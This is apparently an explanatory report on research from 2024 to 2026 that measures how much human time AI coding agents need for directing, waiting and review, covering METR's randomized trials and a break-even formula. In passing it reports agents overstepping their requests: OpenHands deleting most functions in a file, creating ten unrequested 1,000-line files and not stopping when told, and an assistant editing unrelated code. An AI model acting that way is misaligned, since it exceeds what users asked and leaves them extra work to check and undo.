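# How much human time AI agents take to direct and review: the measured evidence, 2024 to 2026

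## What counts as human time when an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running programs, with little or no human input between steps. A person still has to describe the task, answer the agent's questions, check the result and correct any mistakes. Whether delegation saves anything depends on how long this work takes and whose time it uses. Researchers began to measure this time between 2024 and 2026, mostly in software development, where programmers' tools keep dated records of almost everything that happens to a piece of code.

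Most of the agents in these measurements are coding agents. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus describes a coding agent as a large language model in a loop. The model reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, looks at the results, and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Examples include Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot.

### One change, from request to merge

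Software teams keep their code in a shared repository. To change it, a developer works on a separate version, called a branch, and then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the branch into the shared code. *About pull requests*, a user guide from the code-hosting service GitHub, lists what a pull request brings together: the description and discussion, the history of the changes, the results of automated tests, the line-by-line differences, and a box showing which reviews or checks are outstanding.

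In code review, a colleague reads a change before it is merged. The practice goes back to the formal inspections Michael Fagan set out at IBM in 1976. The modern version is lighter, with one or two reviewers reading a small change when they have time and leaving comments. Even so, Monperrus, drawing on older research at Google, estimates that it takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours in large organisations.

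A background agent works unattended while its user does something else, and reports back when it finishes or gets stuck. GitHub (2025) calls its Copilot coding agent an "asynchronous, autonomous background agent". GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* distinguishes this kind of agent from the "agent mode" in a developer's own editor. To get a bug fixed, a developer assigns the agent an issue (a written description of the bug), adds instructions if they like, and can type corrections while the agent runs. In its tutorial, GitHub suggests that the user start a second task in the meantime. When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request and names the developer as a reviewer. The developer can then approve and merge the change, edit the code personally, or ask for a fix in a comment, which restarts the agent.

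In many teams, someone other than the developer who asked the agent for a change must approve it, because GitHub does not count that developer's approval when a repository requires approvals. By default, a person must also click a button before certain automated workflows run on the agent's code. GitHub advises inspecting the changes first, because those workflows can have access to secrets such as passwords.

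People can spend time stating the task, answering or steering the agent, waiting for it, reading the result, repairing it (rework), and reviewing it as a colleague. Waiting counts as human time only while the developer watches the agent instead of doing other work.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Here is the same change with invented times. On Monday at 9:00 the developer spends 10 minutes writing the request. The agent opens its pull request at 10:00. At 11:00 the developer reads it for 25 minutes and asks for a correction, then spends 5 minutes looking at the new version. At noon the developer asks a colleague for a review. The colleague opens the change at 10:00 on Tuesday, reads for 15 minutes and approves it, and the developer merges it at 10:20.

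| Measure | What it counts | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Active human time | Minutes people spend directing, reading, checking or repairing | 55 minutes: 40 for the developer, 15 for the colleague |
| Elapsed time | Clock time from start to end, including waiting | 25 hours 20 minutes |
| Review latency | How long the change waits for or remains in review | 22 hours 15 minutes, from the request for review to the approval |
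| Review load | Changes each reviewer has to handle in a given period | One of however many the colleague handles that week |

Latency and active time can move in opposite directions, so Meta (2022) measured them separately. Its "Time In Review" is the number of hours a change spends waiting for a reviewer to act, and its "Eyeball Time" is how long reviewers spend looking at the change. Meta wanted to reduce the waiting but feared that pressure for speed would encourage people to approve changes without reading them, so it monitored Eyeball Time as a safeguard. Automatic chat reminders cut average Time In Review by 7%, but that figure doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

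Latency has no single agreed definition. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists several, including the time from opening a pull request to closing it (24 hours 20 minutes in the example) and the time from assigning a review to completing it (22 hours 15 minutes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company's records, measures latency from the first review or comment by a human other than the author until the change merges or closes. By that definition, the latency in the example is five minutes if the developer counts as the author.

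Review load is the number of changes each person has to review. If the number of changes doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, review load doubles, even if each review takes as long as before.

### How researchers get the numbers

Screen recordings come closest to measuring active human time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research organisation METR in which developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The researchers watched 128 recordings, totalling 143 hours, and labelled what the developer was doing at a resolution of about ten seconds, using categories such as writing code, testing, prompting an AI system, waiting for it, reviewing its output and idling. They then discarded issues where they found cheating, where much of the recording was broken, or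 where the recorded time differed from the developer's own report by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours. The method is laborious, and it misses thinking done away from the desk. It also misses the reviewer's time unless the reviewer's screen is recorded too.

Having people time their own tasks takes much less work. The main result of that same trial relies on the minutes developers reported for each task, before and after review. This method works tolerably when a person does one thing at a time, but begins to fail when agents run in the background. In a later round of the experiment, developers told METR (2026) that they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran, and METR judged the recorded times unreliable for those who ran several agents at once. Message timestamps in an agent's session logs avoid relying on memory. METR, for instance, counts each ten-minute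 window in which the user typed something, but this misses time spent reading without typing.

Repository records show latency and load for every change over several years, but almost nothing about how many minutes people spent. Automated entries have to be removed first. At the company that He and colleagues studied, they made up about 38% of the review log. Even among the remaining entries, a human approval with no written comment looks the same whether the reviewer read for an hour or for ten seconds. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) counted reviews and comments, instead of measuring latency, on 33,707 pull requests written by agents. This is probably a better proxy for attention, but it still can't distinguish a careful reader who approves without commenting from a careless one.

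Surveys can cover work that logs don't record, but they depend on what people believe. In a separate study, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answers were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of what they produced. One likely reason for the gap is task substitution, in which people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have done, so the time "saved" would never have been spent. METR also doubts the size of the reported gains because developers in its earlier trial misjudged AI's effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points.

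Survey questions about review also rarely ask for minutes. The 239 respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) ranked eight review activities by how much time each took. For AI-written pull requests, running the code rose about one place in the ranking and writing feedback fell by 0.8 of a place. A reviewer could have given the same ranking even if their total review time had doubled. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. This suggests that the review load grew, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

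### The break-even rule

Suppose a task takes M minutes by hand. Directing an agent takes d minutes and checking its result takes r. With probability p the result is usable; otherwise the person throws it away and does the task by hand. The person always spends d + r, and spends a further M in a share 1 − p of cases, so the expected human time is

d + r + (1 − p)M.

Delegation saves time if this is less than M. Subtracting (1 − p)M from both sides leaves the condition

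d + r < pM.

Directing and checking an agent must together take less time than the work the agent can be expected to spare. Suppose a task takes a person two hours (M = 120), directing the agent takes 10 minutes (d = 10), and checking its work takes 25 (r = 25). If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the expected human time is 10 + 25 + 0.3 × 120 = 71 minutes, which saves 49 minutes. If it succeeds 25% of the time, the expected human time is 125 minutes, five more than doing the task alone. The break-even success rate is p = 35/120, or about 0.29.

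The threshold is low because checking takes much less time here than doing the task. If checking took 80 minutes, the agent would have to succeed three times in four. Even if the agent never failed, each task would still take this person 35 minutes, so they could not get more than about 3.4 times faster without directing or checking more quickly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this limit with Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

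*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, uses a similar rule. It adds the model's running time, an expert's review time, and the full time a human would take to do the task multiplied by 1 − w, where w is how often the expert rated the model's work better than a human professional's. This is a strict test, because a draft can be usable without being better. But the formula leaves out the time spent writing the instructions.

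The rule underestimates the benefit of using agents because people often repair a faulty result instead of starting again. If a repair in the example takes 40 minutes, then even at p = 0.25 the expected human time is 35 + 0.75 × 40 = 65 minutes, compared with 125 for a full redo. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) makes the same simplification in its basic model and treats partial repair and several rounds of interaction as extensions. If a second attempt by the agent takes another d + r and has the same probability of success, it is worth making under the same condition as the first, d + r < pM. Assuming an equal probability is generous, since a task the agent has already failed is likely to be one of the harder ones.

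Unnoticed errors have the opposite effect, and they matter more because they make delegation look better than it is. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding a fault within V minutes, if there is one, is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. In the example, with κ = 10 and p = 0.7, a 25-minute check catches 92% of faulty results and a 10-minute check catches 63%. Cutting the check from 25 minutes to 10 lowers the person's expected time from 68 minutes to 43, partly because they read less and partly because they miss more faults and so redo fewer tasks. (The 71 minutes above assumed a check that catches everything.) The share of tasks that go out with an unnoticed fault rises from 2.5% to 11%. A study that times only the person doing the task would show the time saved but not the later work these faults cause. On these figures, the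 shorter check saves time overall only if a missed fault takes less than about 295 minutes to deal with later. Lijo calls this kind of threshold the break-even defect cost, and proposes that studies report it whenever a tool saves time but lets more errors through.

In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker weighs the effort of checking against their own stake in the result, which can be smaller than the employer's. Some workers therefore rationally delegate tasks and check the results less than would be best for the employer. Because the expected payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, the best choice is nearly always to delegate all or none, and a small difference in how well someone checks can switch them from one to the other.

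The rule also leaves out other people's review time. A colleague would have to review a hand-written change too, so only the extra minutes count. Suppose the colleague needs 15 minutes to review the hand-written version and 45 for the agent's, which is longer and less familiar. The extra 30 minutes arise only when the developer accepts the agent's result, so the team gains if 35 < p(120 − 30), or p is above 0.39. At p = 0.35, a developer who counts only their own minutes will delegate, leaving the team slightly worse off.

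A rule for counting human time on single tasks also cannot show how changes queue for review. Monperrus argues that agents multiply the number of changes while reviewers' hours stay fixed, so review becomes the limit on delivery, and concludes that agents should take over most reviewing as well. The argument draws on existing studies and adds no new measurements, but the claim that review becomes the limit can be tested with repository records.

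### Estimating the time that nobody spent

M, the time the task would take by hand, is the hardest quantity in the rule to observe. Once an agent has done the task, there is no manual version to time, so M has to be estimated from a comparison.

In the randomized trial by Becker and colleagues, developers listed real tasks from their projects, and a simulated coin flip decided, for nearly all the tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Random assignment spreads easy and hard tasks across both groups, so with enough tasks, a difference in average time is the effect of allowing AI. As Lijo points out, a trial in which each task is done once cannot measure the time saved on any particular task, and can only set bounds on the share of tasks where AI helped. Such a trial also covers only work that people are willing to have assigned at random, and METR found that developers held back tasks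 they did not want to do without AI.

Companies seldom assign tools at random, so researchers can use staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on people adopting a tool in different months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use an agent, while colleagues who have not started go from 20 to 22 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 6 − 2 = 4 pull requests a month. The method repeats this calculation for people who adopt at different dates. Comparing the changes removes the effect of anything that affects everyone, such as a busy season or a new company target. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, adopters' output would have changed as their colleagues' did. In their study, He and colleagues check whether adopters' output was already rising beforehand, but they note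 that this check would miss anyone who started working longer hours in the same month they took up AI. Their design estimates changes in output, so it does not show how many minutes anyone spent directing the agents or reading what they wrote.

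## METR's randomized trial of experienced developers and its follow-up

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues compared how long real programming tasks took with and without AI. The result is out of date because the models in the trial are several generations old. But the trial showed how badly people can misjudge the effect of AI on their own time, a problem that affects every later study that relies on people's estimates.

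Earlier experiments had mostly found large gains. In one, developers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56% faster, but the task was small and self-contained, and AI models had probably seen many examples of it in training. Studies of real work had found increases of 14 to 51% in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. AI can raise all of these without saving time, for instance by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by using real tasks and having developers define each one before they knew whether they could use AI.

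### How the trial worked

The 16 developers worked on open-source repositories that they had contributed to for an average of five years, making an average of 1,500 changes. The repositories averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting larger jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. The researchers paid them $150 an hour.

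On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of these tasks and its chat in 48%. Newman (2025) points out in *Not So Fast* that Claude Code and Codex were so new that none of the developers had adopted them. The trial therefore mostly measured people working alongside an AI tool and provides little evidence about background agents.

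The minutes developers reported did not include the days a change spent waiting for a reviewer or the time the reviewer spent on it, so the trial measured only the human time spent by the change's author.

To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. Including the forecast matters because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group: developers expected those tasks to take 116 minutes by hand on average, against 106 for the others. A plain comparison of average times gives a 34% increase with AI. After the adjustment for difficulty, the increase is 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

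### The gap between belief and measurement

Before the trial's results were known, the researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict them. The table converts all the estimates to minutes, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
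| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

The developers forecast that AI tools would save them 24% of their time. After weeks of using the tools on their own work, they still believed the tools had saved them 20%.

The developers' forecasts were too optimistic overall, but they ranked the tasks in roughly the right order. Forecast times had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times, both with and without AI. On tasks where developers expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

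The developers may have been optimistic partly because working with AI can be more pleasant. *Is AI Slowing Us Down?* quotes comments by Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, that it is "easy to optimize for perceived enjoyment rather than time-to-solution". Some other participants told the researchers that tasks took less effort with AI, though one noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. An hour of checking AI output may be less tiring than an hour of writing code, and a study that measures only time would not capture that benefit.

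The finding may have made METR's own staff more cautious. They gave the lowest estimates of any group in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers for how much AI had increased the value of their work.

### Where the extra time went

In the 44 usable screen recordings from tasks that allowed AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information than on tasks that didn't allow it. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for the AI, and further time writing prompts. There was also no activity on the screen for a somewhat larger share of the time.

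These are shares of a longer total, so they overstate the savings. After adjusting for this, Newman found that developers spent about as many minutes as before on testing, debugging and managing code versions, and considerably more minutes idle.

By a rough calculation, review accounted for a large part of the extra time, but not all of it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing takes about 11 minutes (9% of the longer time) and waiting takes about 5 (4%), which together make up 16 of the 19 extra minutes. The developers also saved some time on writing and searching, so prompting and extra idle time must have added about three minutes more than that saving.

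The researchers labelled shorter recordings first, and according to Newman, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the breakdown. Developers also often did not record small corrections they made after a review.

Nobody knows what the developers were doing while idle, but two participants suggested that they might have been distracted. Anthony thought a 30-second wait could turn into half an hour of scrolling through social media. Ruben Bloom said that in his usual work he would look at something else while a prompt ran and carry on long after it had finished. He had since found a setting that rings a bell when the AI is done. If this is typical, some of the lost time came from switching attention, and better notifications might recover it.

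Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and the time they spent requesting and reading the rest did not advance the task. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code by hand. Accepted code also took time to check and fix. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line, all said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

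METR (2025) also had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 whole tasks from two of the trial's repositories with no human help. In 38% of cases, its code passed the tests that the projects' developers had written. METR staff read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge. All 15 had at least three of five kinds of fault, which included missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting.

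The staff estimated that repairing an attempt would take a person 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers had taken about 78 minutes to do the tasks from scratch. By the break-even rule, with repair in place of a full redo, delegation would save time if directing the agent and reading its code took less than 36 minutes. That is a fairly long time for those two steps, so the repairs alone do not explain the slowdown. But the staff made these rough estimates by comparing the agent's code with a finished human version, and a developer without that version might need longer.

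### Explanations and objections

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers were over-optimistic about the AI. They were free to ignore it, so if they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it and the effect would have been close to zero.

The other four explanations concern the work itself:

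- **Familiarity.** The slowdown was larger on tasks of a kind the developer knew well, and on those that needed little documentation. AI was more useful on unfamiliar ground. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when someone saves a change) thought that the task would have taken three hours longer without it.
- **Size and complexity.** Developers said the AI did worse in large codebases. In one case it began editing unrelated parts of a long file.
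- **Unreliable output.** Developers rejected most suggestions and had to clean up many of the rest.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** One developer explained that the model could not know that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility.

The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown. It comes from interviews and from comparing subgroups of an already small set of tasks, and the researchers warn against relying on any single comparison.

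If familiarity and mature code are part of the cause, the result should not apply to every kind of programming. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with AI saving developers a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The developers they studied already worked very fast and had strict standards, which left AI less room to help.

The sample was also small. Three quarters of the developers took longer with AI and a quarter were faster. The main confidence interval treats tasks as independent, although each developer did several. When the researchers allowed for this by resampling developers and then their tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The lower end of the original interval was only a 2% slowdown, so the trial cannot firmly rule out that AI made no difference. It is much stronger evidence against the 20 to 40% time savings that the experts and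 developers had expected.

Another common objection is that the developers did not know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, though 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT, and everyone received brief training. Those with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as those without, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. At first, only one developer was known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI, and including them brings the estimated effect of AI for the experienced group to about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps.

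Inaccurate time reports are a less likely explanation. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' own reports. Participants knew when they were using AI, so they might have tried harder without it. Newman argues that this effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, but the slowdown did not fade. Paying by the hour gave developers no reason to hurry, but this was true with and without AI.

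The developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast, but the difference was not statistically significant, and line counts vary a great deal. If larger tasks explained the slowdown, we would expect developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks to slow down more than the others, but they slowed down less.

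Unfinished work did not distort the result much either. Developers failed to finish seven tasks where AI was forbidden and six where it was allowed, and those who finished everything still had a slowdown of 21%. After the trial, one developer said they would be unlikely to take part again because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

### The second trial

When METR began a new trial in August 2025, that reluctance had become common. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 others joined. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, including smaller and newer projects than those in the first trial. The procedure was much the same, but many open-source developers were now using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

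Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns that people were sharing the first figure online as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement.

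The main difficulty was that people who relied heavily on AI did not want to give it up. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, five of them take 90 minutes each and the other five take 50, so AI saves 30% of the time overall. If the developer submits only the first five to the trial, the measured saving will be about 10%, even if the researchers randomize those tasks properly.

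This argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up. The first trial offers some evidence that they can, since developers overestimated the savings but were roughly right about which tasks would benefit most. The missing developers and the missing tasks therefore both probably make AI look less helpful than it was. METR expects the bias to be limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, but the missing developers may include the most active users of AI.

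The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Someone who expects to lose hours by working without AI has less reason to accept at the lower rate. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that pay also contributed. The two trials are harder to compare because the pay changed and only ten of the original 16 developers returned. Those ten may have been the ones who minded least about working without AI, so the change from 19% more time with AI to 18% less does not reliably measure how much the tools improved.

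Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the tasks that were going slowly, the remaining ones would make working by hand look faster than it is, which would again understate the time AI saves. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would only partly correct this, since a task can turn out to be harder than the developer forecast.

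METR (2026) noted in a progress report that, by February 2026, many developers were using agents on several tasks at once. This could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a developer starts an agent on one task, spends the next hour writing code for another, and then takes ten minutes to check the agent's work. If they record 70 minutes for the agent's task, the trial misses most of the time saved. If they record ten minutes, it may miss time spent answering the agent's questions. Those interruptions could also lengthen the task they were doing by hand, which would make AI look better.

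Other problems affect how much benefit the saved time represents. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, favouring work that AI does well (task substitution). Developers also reported that the finished work could differ, for example in code quality or the number of tests. If AI led them to write more useful tests, the time comparison understates its benefit, and if the code was worse, someone may have to spend more time on it later.

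METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. Correcting for the missing tasks and people would move the estimates towards larger savings but would not make them more precise. METR also thinks AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly based on conversations with participants. That is plausible, but the first trial showed that developers' impressions of time saved can be unreliable.

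An outside reanalysis of the data METR released gives some idea of how much selection could matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall, 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%.

TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings, which brought the overall saving to about 20%. TFD chose its values, including the one-hour threshold, to produce a high number rather than a best guess. Even so, a 20% saving is much smaller than the speedups some developers reported to METR.

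METR has considered several ways around the problem. It could run shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that more people would accept working without AI. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Analysing session logs, as METR (2026) has also done, does not require anyone to give up AI, but the logs do not show how long the same work would take without it. Giving everyone the same task allows a direct comparison and stops participants from choosing what to submit, but the task is less like their own work.

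## Two experiments that timed people's active minutes with agents

In two experiments, one in 2025 and one in 2026, researchers chose the tasks and tried to count only the time people were engaged, excluding time an agent worked alone. Every participant had some form of AI throughout.

### A coding agent against an assistant

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in April and May 2025. Copilot completes code as the developer types, answers questions in a chat panel and proposes edits, which the developer accepts or rejects. OpenHands can also browse the web, and it works through a request without asking for approval at each step. Three of the four researchers list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands.

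The 20 participants were students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Three quarters had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on two tasks of the same type: collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing package, or fixing a bug. One data task was to compile a list of at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii, and advise on the best season to sell. One bug made a program crash when a data file contained commands in lower case. The researchers picked problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone, so that a human would have something to contribute.

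| | GitHub Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| Human time, for people who solved the task | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| The same, plus the agent's running time | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The standard errors are consistent with each person doing one task with each tool, which would mean 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. The difference is large for such a small study (p = 0.02), and it cannot come from one group being more skilled, because everyone used both tools. Nobody solved either data task with Copilot in the time allowed.

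The comparison of minutes is weaker, because it covers only the people who got the right answer. For example, the OpenHands average includes data tasks, which no one solved with Copilot. Chen and colleagues report a significant difference in time (p = 0.01), presumably after adjusting for which problem each person had. Without adjustment, the averages differ by 12.6 minutes, with a margin of error of at least 13.

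Leaving out the failures probably also understates the agent's advantage, since the break-even rule counts failed attempts and Copilot users failed three times in four. If every failed attempt had taken the full 40 minutes, Copilot users would have spent about 725 minutes to get 5 correct solutions, or 145 minutes per solution, and OpenHands users 470 minutes to get 12, or 39 minutes per solution. The real totals are probably lower, since some people must have stopped early, thinking they had finished.

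### What the clock left out

Chen and colleagues counted time differently for the two tools. For Copilot, they counted the whole session, reasoning that the user is constantly involved. For OpenHands, they added up the gaps between the agent's last action before each user message and its first action after it. Each gap covers reading what the agent did and writing the next request.

This misses any reading people do while the agent is still running, and it seems to miss the final check too. Suppose a participant reads the agent's first attempt for six minutes, asks for a correction, then reads the new version for five minutes and accepts it. The total includes the six minutes but not the five, because no message follows the second reading. With Copilot, both would count. The 12.5 minutes is therefore probably too low, and it leaves out the checking time that matters most in deciding whether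 delegation is worthwhile.

The study also measured little of the time spent working out what to ask for, because participants typically pasted the researchers' task description straight into the chat. Chen and colleagues suspect that participants spent most of the 12.5 minutes understanding the agent's work, and that checking may be a heavier burden with agents than with code completion. They could not test this because they could not separate reading time from writing time.

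Once the agent's running time is included, people finished no sooner with OpenHands than with Copilot. They save time only if they can do something useful during the roughly 15 minutes the agent is working. They would need to use about three of those minutes well to match Copilot, and all of them to save half their time. The participants had only one task, so the experiment could not show how much of the wait people can use. Some developers in METR's first trial suspected that they drifted off while waiting for AI, which is some reason to doubt that people can use all of it.

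In the recordings and logs, Copilot users spent a lot of time installing the right version of Python and the packages the code needed, which one said took about eight minutes. They also had to run the code themselves and pass any errors back to the chat. The agent, OpenHands, did most of this unprompted, and its users spent their time asking it to run the code, explain its changes and fix what did not work.

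### What participants found hard

Many participants struggled to follow what the agent had done. 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than OpenHands's, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. One asked OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another had not expected it to create ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. Others found it hard to control or said it did not stop when it should have. An agent that writes unnecessary code adds to the human work even if the result is correct, because the extra code takes time to read.

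Participants also complained about waiting for OpenHands, which took longer to respond than Copilot. One described "just kind of sitting there". Some also felt left out of the work. One said that Copilot's bad code and errors had helped them understand the changes, which suggests that people had been learning about the code through some of the effort the agent saved. They might need that knowledge later to review or repair the code.

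Participants found the agent less mentally demanding, and most strongly agreed that it let them do things they could not have done with earlier tools. But they were no more satisfied with it overall, and on balance they did not want to switch to it from Copilot, even though they had solved fewer tasks with Copilot. Most developers in METR's first trial also kept using a tool that had slowed them down, so willingness to use a tool seems to be a poor guide to the time it saves.

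Both results can be right, even though they come from the same spring and partly from the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR compared experts working with and without AI in code they knew well, while Chen and colleagues compared two AI tools used by students on problems someone else had chosen. An agent could easily outperform Copilot for those students and still be slower than an expert working by hand in familiar code. The models are now several generations old, and experienced users would probably direct an agent faster than these beginners did. But real work can last for days and includes planning, which the Chen study left out by supplying the tasks.

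### Eight active hours as a budget

Better models do not automatically need less supervision. METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work people can hand over. A model may need help half as often, but its failures are likely to be more complicated, so each one takes a person longer to fix. Some work is also worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR says that working out how much AI speeds up research requires measuring the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand.

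METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot that limited each participant to eight hours of active time. Participants all tried to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on new examples). Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic.

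People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 active hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That is 45% less human time, which METR calls a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR reviews this kind of note less than its full research posts, and the pilot's main purpose was to try out the method.

A limit on active hours suits background agents better than a limit on clock time. In the OpenHands study, the 40 minutes ran down even when the participant had nothing to do. If only active time counts, people can do something else while an agent runs without using up their budget. This encourages them to write fuller instructions and interrupt less, as they would at work if their attention were the scarce resource. Researchers also don't have to divide an hour between several agents, as long as they can tell when the person is working on the task at all.

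But a limit on human time does not by itself limit how long the agents run or how much computing they use. Suppose one model finishes in an hour and needs 15 minutes of checking, while another runs all night and needs 10. The second scores better on active time, but the user has to wait until morning and may pay far more for computing, so a team with a deadline might reasonably prefer the first.

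Making a script faster suits this design because the result is a number. Researchers can track the best running time against the active hours spent and find when one group matches the other's final result. The measured speed-up depends on how quickly progress slows. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 40 in their first four hours, but only to 38 after eight. If people with a newer model reached 38 minutes after four hours, they would have needed half the active time, a twofold speed-up, although their script was only two minutes faster than the other group's at that point. The 1.8 in METR's pilot likewise applies to one level of performance on one task, and the ratio could be quite different for an easier target.

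### From a faster model to time saved

Because both groups in the pilot had an AI model, METR avoided the selection problem that weakened its second trial, in which developers held back work they did not want to do without AI. The price is that the result compares two models and does not show how much time either saves over working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead made the task take 19% longer, as the much older models did in METR's first trial, the figure for Fable 5 would be about 1.5. (Both sums assume that the 1.8 would hold at whatever level of performance people reached by hand.)

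One way to fill the gap is to estimate the time without AI. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes doing this for a set of tasks, with 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter as an example, and then timing people who do them with the latest model. The post estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times that in specialised fields such as AI research. An AI company could afford this, but the accuracy of the result would depend on the estimates. If the interpreter took 40 hours by hand instead of 80, the apparent speed-up would be twice the true one.

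The 1.8-fold figure also does not measure what the people contributed. If Fable 5 could have reached the same running time without steering, most of the 4.4 hours were unnecessary, and delegation can save more time than the pilot suggests. But the hours were worthwhile if it would have got stuck early on without help. Researchers need to compare runs with and without a person to tell these cases apart.

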